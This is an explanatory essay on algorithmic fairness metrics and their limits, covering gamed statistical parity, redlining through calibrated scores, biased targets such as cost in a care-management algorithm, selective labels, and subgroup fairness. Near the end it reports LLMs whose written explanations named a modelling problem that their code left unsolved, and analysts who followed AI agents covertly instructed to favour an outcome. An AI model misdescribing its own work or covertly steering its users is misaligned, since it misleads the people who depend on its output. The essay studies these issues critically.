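| Applicants who would repay and get a loan | 98% | 50% |
| Applicants who would default and get a loan | 50% | 2% |
| Borrowers who repay | 94% | 75% |

No metric built from group, score and outcome can fault one lender and clear the other, and combining several such metrics does not help.

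Satisfying equalised odds is as ambiguous as failing it. The ancestry lender can satisfy it by ignoring family background and using the financial record alone, but the wealth lender can do so only by subtracting 1 from the wealth of applicants in group A and adding 1 in group B. Equally wealthy people then get different scores because of their group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". The two lenders' adjusted scores again have identical statistics.

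Even with every feature, an auditor could not tell from the data alone whether the system is just. In these data, wealth equals the background term plus the financial record, and one table with all three columns is compatible with both causal accounts. The result of a conditional statistical parity test depends on which column the auditor holds fixed. The groups get loans equally often among applicants with equal wealth, but not among those with equal financial records. An auditor has to know what the columns mean to choose between these comparisons.

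Someone who thinks that group B is poor because of past injustice may object to lending by wealth as well, and so judge both lenders alike. But the table doesn't show how group B came to be poor, so this objection also depends on a fact outside it. Hardt and colleagues conclude that equalised odds can reveal possible problems, but that neither passing nor failing it proves anything about fairness.

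### Passing a metric on purpose

An organisation that knows which metric an auditor will use can also discriminate without failing it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a firm that meets statistical parity by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a protected group, so that their poor results will "justify" rejecting the group later. Suppose the firm in the hiring example interviews 400 qualified people from group A and 400 unqualified people from group B, out of 1,000 applicants from each group. Both selection rates are 40% and the impact ratio is 1.0, yet none of the 200 qualified people in group B gets an interview. The paper reports that firms whose auditors count interviews with minority candidates apparently do something similar, inviting enough of these candidates but taking less care to invite the strongest.

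The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that several metrics are open to such masking, and that statistical parity is especially easy to game. Error rates would reveal the disparity at this firm, since its true positive rate is 80% in group A and zero in group B. But a firm can game error rates too if "qualified" covers both the barely competent and the outstanding. It could interview the strongest 400 of group A's 500 qualified applicants and the weakest 160 of group B's 200, along with 20% of the unqualified people in each group. Equalised odds would then hold exactly, even though the firm would not interview the 40 best applicants in group B.

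An employer's ignorance can have the same effect as malice. Dwork and colleagues imagine that one group steers its most talented students towards engineering and the other steers them towards finance. An employer who doesn't know this and recruits economists from both groups at equal rates gets the best of one group and passes over the best of the other. Removing group membership from the data would not help, because the employer went wrong by ignoring it.

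Calibration can be gamed in a different way, which Corbett-Davies and Goel compare to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose risk of default is below 20%. It serves two districts of 1,000 people each, and in both districts Black and white residents have the same mix of risks.

| | Mostly Black district | Mostly white district |
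|---|---|---|
| Black / white residents | 800 / 200 | 200 / 800 |
| Residents at 10% risk | 750 | 950 |
| Residents at 70% risk | 250 | 50 |
| Average risk | 25% | 13% |

The bank ignores income and credit history and scores people by district alone. Everyone in the mostly Black district has a score of 25%, because (750 × 10% + 250 × 70%) / 1,000 = 25%, and the bank refuses them all, including the 750 low-risk people it would lend to with full information. Everyone in the mostly white district has a score of 13% and gets a loan, including 50 people at 70% risk.

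The score is perfectly calibrated. Among both Black and white residents, 25% of those who score 25% default, and 13% of those who score 13% do. Yet the bank turns away 600 of the 790 low-risk Black residents (76%) and 150 of the 910 low-risk white residents (16%). It also loses money by refusing profitable customers, which is why Corbett-Davies and Goel count the practice as discrimination in the economist's sense.

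A test for statistical parity would flag this bank, because it approves 20% of Black residents and 80% of white residents. But a fair rule can also produce a gap in approvals, because of infra-marginality, and the bank can defend itself by pointing to its calibrated score. To refute that defense, an auditor needs the individual facts that the bank left out. With those facts, the same 20% cut-off would approve 79% of Black residents and 91% of white residents.

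A decision-maker can do this without districts by pooling the low-risk and high-risk members of any group and giving them all their average score, which remains calibrated. If that average is on the unfavourable side of the cut-off, everyone in the pool gets the worse decision. A court could also pool white defendants whose average risk is low and so detain none of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a court using rough categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" can set the boundaries at different risks for each group, keep every category calibrated, and detain people from one group while releasing equally risky people from the other. They add that inexperienced designers can cause similar harm by accident if they leave out a feature that predicts risk.

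### Treating similar people alike

Dwork and colleagues proposed to compare individuals instead of averages. Their principle, individual fairness, is that a system should treat similar people similarly. It needs a measure *d*(*x*, *y*) of how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people with nothing relevant in common. A decision rule *M* gives each person a probability of each outcome. The rule is fair if, for every pair of people,

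D(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D is just the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most five percentage points. Within this limit, the lender may choose whatever rule suits its business best.

The condition rules out the schemes above if *d* reflects the relevant facts. Two people at 10% risk are alike as borrowers, so the bank could not refuse one and accept the other because they live in different districts. The firm also could not interview 80% of the qualified people in group A and none in group B.

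Individual fairness does not imply statistical parity. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in selection rates that individual fairness allows equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. In the hiring example, suppose qualified people are at distance 0 from each other and distance 1 from unqualified people. Group A has 50% qualified applicants and group B has 20%, so 30% of group B would have to move a distance of 1. Individual fairness therefore allows the selection rates to differ by up to 30 percentage points.

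That freedom can be abused. Dwork and colleagues consider a minority that makes up 10% of the population. In this minority, 90% of people have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A hostile lender could show people with low scores an insulting advertisement instead of the one it ordinarily shows them. It would treat people with similar scores alike, but drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of its other customers.

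The main difficulty is who decides which people are similar. If the redlining bank may choose the similarity measure *d*, it can declare that residents of different districts are dissimilar, and its rule then passes. Dwork and colleagues want *d* to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They describe finding such a measure as one of the most challenging parts of their approach. Credit scores and college admission formulas already serve as rough measures of similarity, and software could learn more of them from data. But comparing people from different groups may need human judgement. An admissions office might hold that the strongest students from poor schools are similar to the strongest from rich schools even if their marks are lower. People who disagree about affirmative action will disagree about that comparison,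 and the formula gives no way to settle the disagreement.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's single cut-off reflects one view of which people are similar, namely those who are equally risky. Whether a system is judged just then depends on which facts were used to estimate risk.

### Asking what would happen if someone's race were different

Causal definitions of fairness address the missing information directly, by asking how a person's group came to affect the decision. Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced the best-known one, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. If *X* stands for everything the decision-maker observes about a person, *D* for the decision and *D*(*a*′) for the decision had the person belonged to group *a*′, the condition is

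E[*D*(*a*′) | *X*] = E[*D* | *X*]

The counterfactual covers indirect effects too. If a person of another race would have gone to a better school and scored higher on a test, the calculation has to use the higher score. Path-specific fairness instead lets an auditor accept some of the ways race influences a decision and reject others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with college admissions. Race affects applicants' schooling, which affects both their preparation and their admissions test scores. A college may accept race's influence through preparation but reject its influence on test scores through other routes, such as access to coaching.

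These definitions can distinguish the two lenders. Under path-specific fairness, the ancestry lender is unfair because it uses family background, while the wealth lender is fair if the auditor regards wealth as a legitimate ground. Under counterfactual fairness, both are unfair if race influences wealth. But the auditor must supply the causal model, since Hardt and colleagues proved that the same data can fit two different ones.

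A deeper objection to counterfactual fairness is that it is unclear what changing someone's race would mean. Nilforoshan and colleagues cite the statisticians' motto "no causation without manipulation". Researchers can measure what a drug does because they can give it or withhold it, but nobody can assign a race to an applicant and leave the rest of that person's life untouched. Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by changing only what the decision-maker perceives, for instance by sending employers identical applications under different names. This can show how a recruiter reacts to a name, but not how growing up Black affects a person's schooling or savings, which counterfactual fairness is meant to include.

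Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that causal criteria can have strange consequences even if one grants that the counterfactuals make sense. In their admissions example, the college sees only race and test score, and counterfactual fairness requires it to admit everyone with the same probability. Suppose scores are either high or low, and white applicants with high scores have the best chance of admission, *q*. Had they been Black, some would have scored high and others low, so counterfactual fairness requires *q* to be an average of the chances of Black high scorers and Black low scorers. Neither chance can exceed *q*, the highest, so both must equal *q*. White low scorers would also have had one of those two scores had they been Black, so their chance is *q* as well, and the college has to run a lottery that ignores academic ability. If it also knew the applicants' ages, and race had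 no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

The argument assumes that a change of race could turn any score into any other. If race instead lowered every Black applicant's score by the same number of points, the college could compensate by lowering the cut-off for them by that number, and no lottery would follow. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such a uniform effect unlikely. A lottery also doesn't follow from some versions of path-specific fairness, which compare people on fewer characteristics than the college observes.

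Nilforoshan and colleagues consider people who want a college to produce graduates and who either value racial diversity or are neutral about it. They prove that, for almost every possible population, if an admissions policy satisfies path-specific fairness, there is another feasible policy that all these people would prefer. The same is true of a causal version of equalised odds, which compares applicants who would graduate if admitted. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college could have both more graduates and a more diverse class by dropping any of the causal constraints they tested.

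This result counts against causal fairness only if diversity and the number of graduates are the right measures of a good policy. Someone who believes that an applicant must never lose a place because of a biased test may accept fewer graduates to uphold that principle. The result does not favour the ordinary metrics either, because Nilforoshan and colleagues show that it also holds for standard equalised odds.

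### Comparing a model's reasons

Another group of proposals examines how a system reaches its decisions. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as achieving equal treatment if the features' contributions to its predictions have the same distribution in every group. It measures these contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is revealed to the model, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed.

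Mougan and colleagues test for this by training a second model, the inspector, to predict people's group from the Shapley values alone. If the inspector does no better than chance, the test finds no sign of unequal treatment. If it does better, the auditor can see which features revealed the group. On US census data about income, inspectors could distinguish racial groups better from the Shapley values than from the first model's predictions, and education was a strong indicator of group.

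Mougan and colleagues prove that equal treatment implies statistical parity, because the contributions add up to the prediction, apart from a constant. Statistical parity does not imply equal treatment, because differences in the contributions can cancel out. In their example, a model adds two features. In one group the first feature lies between −3 and −1 and the second averages 2, while in the other group the features' distributions are swapped. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, so selection rates are equal at every cut-off, but the inspector could easily identify the groups. Ferrara (2026), one of the co-authors, explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the final result.

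The example probably does not show unequal treatment, however. The model adds the same two numbers for everybody, so two people with the same features always get the same score for the same reasons. The inspector detects only that the groups have different features. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the features are legitimate grounds for the decision or stand-ins for group membership. Equal treatment, as the test defines it, also implies statistical parity, so any model that fails parity fails this stricter test too. The test therefore repeats all of parity's false alarms, including failing the flawless hiring model because more people in group A are qualified.

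A natural fix is to compare only people who are alike in relevant respects. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, require that people with the same task-relevant features get explanations with the same distribution, whatever their group. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group and are both approved, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other. Outcome metrics show no difference because both were approved. Ferrara describes a related test for rankings, which removes whatever the relevant features can explain and checks whether the remainder depends on group. Both tests require someone to decide which features are relevant, as individual fairness does.

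The explanations may also be unreliable. Shapley values and similar methods usually approximate a finished model's behaviour from outside, and Popoola and Sheppard cite experiments in which researchers built discriminatory models that produced innocent-looking explanations. They argue that this weakness is permanent, because whether the basis for a model's decision would change with a person's group is a causal question, which can't be answered from observed data without causal assumptions. In their view, such after-the-fact methods may uncover bias but cannot certify that a model is fair.

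Some researchers therefore build the requirement into training. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) uses feature contributions to find the features responsible for unequal reasoning. In experiments on eight real datasets, correcting for these features made both the reasoning and the outcomes fairer but slightly reduced performance. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) compares this approach with training a model to meet an outcome metric. Models trained to meet the metric reached parity by favouring the disadvantaged group enough to offset the bias in the data, much as the wealth lender could satisfy equalised odds only by scoring equally wealthy people differently.

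*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) trains a model to give the same explanations for people in different groups who have the same recorded outcome. This avoids the false alarm about the flawless hiring model, because it compares qualified applicants only with each other. But the comparison depends on the company having accurately recorded who was qualified.

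## When the model predicts the wrong thing

Equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration all compare a system's output with a recorded target, such as a new arrest or a missed loan payment. The target often stands in for something harder to observe, such as a crime or an illness. If it measures this less accurately for one group than for another, the target is biased. A model trained on it can pass all three tests and still underestimate one group's needs or overestimate the danger that group poses.

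### The care-management algorithm

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They cite industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the US each year.

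Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, its predictions and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

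The score looked fair when judged by cost but not when judged by health. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

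An accurate prediction of cost underestimates how ill Black patients are, because hospitals and doctors spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, and some doctors may treat Black patients differently. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

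Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect on the programme. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, they trained three new models on the same data, each to predict a different target, and examined the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

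| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. Yet a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which one to use, because each model predicted all the outcomes reasonably well.

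Doctors had a say in enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the ones with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and Obermeyer and colleagues then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

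New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software as Impact Pro, on 25 October 2019. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that the regulators told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias* reports that in December, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked two federal agencies and five large insurers what they were doing about algorithmic bias.

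### Why the metrics miss it

UnitedHealth's reply was accurate, and a fairness audit that used cost as its target would have supported it. Suppose, for example, that each chronic condition costs $2,500 a year in group A and $1,750 in group B, because people in group B get less care. A programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, and the score predicts every patient's cost exactly.

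| Chronic conditions | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in group A | $7,500 | $10,000 | $12,500 | $15,000 |
| Cost in group B | $5,250 | $7,000 | $8,750 | $10,500 |

A patient in group A qualifies with four conditions, while a patient in group B needs six. The score still satisfies equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration perfectly, because it identifies everyone who will cost $10,000 or more and nobody else.

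Statistical parity does not depend on the target, but it can also fail to settle whether the outcome is unjust. If the two groups were equally ill, group B would get fewer places and the audit would show a gap. The company could answer that fewer people in group B will cost $10,000, much as the flawless hiring model selected fewer people from the group with fewer qualified applicants. If group B is sicker, the gap may disappear. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. In group A, 300 have four or more conditions. In group B, 500 do, of whom 300 have six or more. If the programme admits people in group A who have at least four conditions, but only those in group B who have at least six, it admits 300 from each group.

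| | Group A, judged by cost | Group B, judged by cost | Group A, judged by illness | Group B, judged by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The programme turns away 200 people in group B who have four or five conditions, but admits everyone in group A who is equally ill. The true positive rate for illness is the only figure in the table that shows this.

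In the real hospital, Black patients were 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. About 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients qualified this way, an impact ratio of about 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, white patients would wrongly have appeared to be the disadvantaged group.

Training a model to satisfy a metric does not help if the metric uses the same biased target as the model. Baumann reports simulations of lending in which the true outcome was unrelated to group membership but the recorded outcome was not. Removing group membership from the model's inputs solved the problem, because the bias could enter the model only through that input. Every other fairness constraint failed. The hospital software, by contrast, already ignored race but could still learn the unequal pattern of spending from past claims.

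### Arrests in place of offences

Corbett-Davies and Goel call target bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but they usually have records only of arrests and convictions. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute, for example, judged the score by new arrests. If police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, its members are more likely to be arrested for the same offence.

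Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend. Police arrest 300 of the reoffenders in group A, 200 in group B, and no one innocent. We can compare a model that predicts offences perfectly with one that predicts arrests perfectly, measuring both against arrests.

| | Offence model, group A | Offence model, group B | Arrest model, group A | Arrest model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
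| People marked high-risk | 400 | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 14% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 75% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The offence model fails the audit and seems unfair to group B. The arrest model passes, even though it marks 50% more people as high-risk in group A than in group B and both groups offend equally often.

How far this applies depends on the crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that US police are substantially more likely to arrest minorities who commit drug crimes than white people who do the same. For violent crime, they cite Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), who found that the racial make-up of people arrested matched victims' reports. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore consider arrests for violent crime a better target for prediction. But *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) cites later research in which Fogliato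 and colleagues question whether arrests measure offending equally well across races.

When a model's target is biased, giving the model more information can make it worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up a given arrest record there, so that person has probably offended less. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the same person is also less likely to offend in future, but may be more likely to be arrested. A model that includes neighbourhood will predict arrests better and offences worse.

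Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Among people who are alike on a model's other features, an extra feature may be associated with a higher rate of the recorded outcome but a lower rate of the true one, or the reverse. Leaving that feature out then improves predictions of the true outcome, assuming the feature has a linear effect on the prediction. A developer who measures accuracy only on arrests would keep it.

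### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes the recorded outcomes are correct but many others are missing. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes appear in the data (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

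Suppose a bank approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in each group, and 450 of the approved applicants in each group repay. Selection rates and precision are equal, so the bank satisfies statistical parity and predictive parity. Suppose also that 50 of the rejected applicants in group A would have repaid, compared with 250 in group B. The bank then approved 90% of the applicants who would repay in group A (450 of 500) but only 64% in group B (450 of 700). The bank's records are identical for the two groups, and from them alone, the true positive rate in either group could be anything from 47%, if all the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if none would.

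Auditors often test a lending model only on applicants the bank approved, because outcomes for rejected applicants are missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research showing that this misrepresents the accuracy and fairness of lending models for all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers using a second model to predict the missing outcomes and computing the metrics from those predictions. The audit is then only as reliable as the second model, which may also have been trained on approved applicants.

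Corbett-Davies and Goel point to another partial remedy. Human decisions are often somewhat random, so researchers can learn about detained defendants from similar ones whom a judge happened to release. This doesn't work for defendants whom no judge would release.

A decision can also change an outcome without hiding it. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) gives the example of child welfare, where an agency decides which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The agency might help 50 of 100 children with similar files and leave the rest alone. If 10% of the children it helps later come to harm, compared with 40% of the others, the recorded rate of harm is 25%. But the agency needs to know the risk of leaving a child alone, which is 40%. A model trained on the recorded outcomes will underestimate the danger to the children whom the agency's help protects.

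If *X* stands for what the agency knows about a child, *T* = 0 means that it did not intervene, *Y* is the recorded outcome and *Y*(0) is the outcome without intervention, the remedy is

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

In other words, developers should train the model only on children whom the agency left alone. The equation assumes that *X* includes everything relevant that influenced the agency's choice, and that the agency left some children of every kind alone. If caseworkers acted on warning signs they did not record, the children they left alone were safer than their files suggest, and the model will still underestimate the risk.

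### How common the problem is

Badly chosen targets occur in more than one product, though nobody seems to have counted how many systems in use have them. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of ten widely used health-risk algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Coston describes a UK welfare system that was meant to detect fraud but used any inaccuracy in a claim as its target, so honest mistakes counted too. St George's Medical School used past admissions decisions as a stand-in for merit, and its algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities.

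Developers increasingly ask AI models to write prediction software, and Zhang and Coston tested whether these models account for the effect of past decisions on outcomes. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic prediction tasks in child welfare, health care and employment. Without guidance, the six models in the first round, in August 2026, never wrote code that corrected for past decisions in child welfare or health care, but did so in 20% of their employment responses. Among five newer models, the rates were 23% in child welfare, 2% in health care and 78% in employment. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not solve it.

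When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the method, 99–100% of responses were correct. For the newer models, a simple description of how decisions affected outcomes was usually enough. To write either prompt, the analyst has to know about the problem already. Analysts also might not question a model's choice. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

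### Better measurement

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable". In the test with the manufacturer, they kept the data, features and training method and changed only the target. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that developers must choose and measure the target carefully, and that imposing a fairness metric generally cannot make up for a bad target. Coston adds that a gap in a metric and evidence that the model predicts the wrong quantity call for different responses. Developers often retrain the model to shrink the gap, whereas evidence of the wrong quantity should make them reconsider the target.

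Group comparisons are still useful under this approach. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias by comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were, instead of how much their care cost. They could do this because they had health records that an outside auditor would rarely have.

Researchers have proposed tests for finding a bad target earlier. Coston's test checks whether a model predicts an acceptable outcome, such as success on a course, better than something it should not predict, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. A model that does not pass may still be valid.

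*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) estimates how hard it is for a model to learn the patterns in each group's data under a given target. A large difference between groups suggests that the target picks out different kinds of people in each. Among 1,024 patients from the care-management data, this difficulty differed significantly between high-risk Black and white patients when the target was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. The test can help developers choose between targets, but only if someone has already recorded a better one.

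Even with good records, the choice of target is partly a moral one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost model, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. The objection is that use is the wrong basis for allocating help when people have unequal access to care. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies might reasonably predict avoidable costs, while one that wants to help the sickest patients might predict the number of chronic conditions. But doctors miss more illness in people with poor access to care, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out, so a count of diagnosed conditions may still understate how ill Black patients are.

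For some purposes, no better target exists. Many crimes never come to the attention of the police, and a label such as "investigation-worthy", which Amsterdam used in a welfare-fraud model, records someone's opinion. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites proposals to use latent-variable models, which estimate something unobservable from several imperfect measures of it. The estimate is only as good as the assumptions about each measure's errors. If all the measures come from the same police force, they may share a bias.

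Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample where possible, and otherwise testing how the model would perform under a range of plausible assumptions. Developers can also leave out features with no direct connection to the risk. Using a synthetic version of the care-management data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost, one on all available features and the other on current health alone. The simpler model identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients at every programme size.

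They could confirm the improvement because the data recorded later illness. When they tried the same approach on 25,918 felony cases, they had to simulate who would reoffend. Leaving out neighbourhood helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest record. It hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. They could not tell from the arrest data which was true. Coston argues that in such cases developers may have to ask whether the task is suitable for prediction.

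## How the choice of groups and the pooling of decisions hide disparities

Even with a sound target, the result of an audit depends on which people the auditor averages together. Suppose 250 blue men, 250 blue women, 250 green men and 250 green women apply to a company. It selects every blue man, every green woman and nobody else.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
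| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Blue and green | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1.0 by colour and 1.0 by sex, yet blue women and green men have no chance of being selected. If half the people in each combination of colour and sex are qualified, equal opportunity holds too, because the true positive rate is 50% for blue people, green people, men and women.

### Subgroup fairness

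Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe the same pattern with race and sex in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They call it fairness gerrymandering, though it can also arise by accident. They found similar disparities when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

An auditor could catch this company by checking all four combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, so 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten in each. Auditors also cannot demand parity for every conceivable group, since any imperfect model does badly by the group of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a reasonably simple rule can pick out from people's protected traits. For each such group *g*, they require

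P(*g*) × |P(selected | *g*) − P(selected)| ≤ γ

where P(*g*) is the group's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. Blue women are 25% of the applicants and their selection rate is 50 percentage points below average, so the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For blue people as a whole it is zero.

Multiplying by the group's size stops tiny groups, whose rates vary a lot by chance, from dominating the audit, but it also leaves them with little protection. Suppose a company selects half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them. The left side is then 0.005, so the company passes with a tolerance of 0.01. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, cite this weakness as a reason to look for a different test.

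Finding the worst-treated group is a prediction problem, because a rule that describes people the company usually rejects also predicts rejection. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to a learning task. Computer scientists expect that no fast method can always solve this task, even when the rules are simple, but ordinary learning methods often succeed on such tasks in practice.

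Kearns and colleagues tried this with data on 1,994 US communities. One model predicted which communities had high rates of violent crime, while a second used 18 features, mostly about race, to search for groups of communities with unusual false positive rates. Whenever the second model found a large enough disparity, the training procedure penalised the first for it. This produced models that had fairly even false positive rates and still predicted much better than a rule that marked every community as low-crime. The test did not involve decisions about individuals, and the researchers measured the results on the training data.

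### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, extend calibration in a similar way. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated in every one of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. For each group *S* and each score *v*,

|P(outcome | score = *v*, member of *S*) − *v*| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The groups must be fairly large, and a simple computation on people's data must be able to identify them, but they need not involve protected traits.

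This condition can detect redlining by the bank described earlier, whose score was calibrated for both Black and white residents. If the collection includes a group of low-risk people in the mostly Black district, such as residents with steady incomes and clean credit records, the score fails the condition because it overstates their risk.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that developers can make any score multicalibrated without reducing its accuracy. They prefer multicalibration to equal error rates because even excellent forecasts can produce unequal error rates when base rates differ, as with infra-marginality.

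Multicalibration addresses only discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from data, and cannot correct a biased target. The care-management software could have been multicalibrated for cost and still have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

Multicalibration can also require much more data than ordinary calibration. Developers can achieve ordinary calibration by giving everyone the base rate, which requires estimating only one average. For an average calibration error of ε, this takes a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/ε². *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for ordinary calibration. With a fixed number of groups, the rate is again 1/ε², but *k* overlapping groups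 can split the population into as many as 2^*k* parts, and estimating an average for each part may take a lot of data.

Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, proves that for some collections of groups, training a multicalibrated score is computationally easier than measuring how far a given score falls short. This is a problem for a regulator who wants to check someone else's score. A stricter version of multicalibration, which lets the auditor choose a different group for each value of the score, is easier to check. Any score that passes the stricter test is also multicalibrated in the ordinary sense, but one that fails might be too.

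### Groups too small to judge

Small groups are hard to audit even when someone has identified them. If a company rejects 90% of all applicants, it will reject all 20 members of a fairly treated group about 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that, at this rejection rate, a group must have at least 35 members, all rejected, before the gap is too large to attribute to chance. If the company rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten to meet the same standard.

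*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. Suppose a group's selection rate is 15 percentage points below everyone else's. If the confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 26 points, the measure is 4. If it runs from −3 to 33, the measure is zero. This avoids many false alarms, but a zero can mean either that the company treats the group fairly or that the group is too small to tell. An auditor who reports every zero as a pass can therefore miss unfair treatment of the smallest groups.

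### Simpson's paradox

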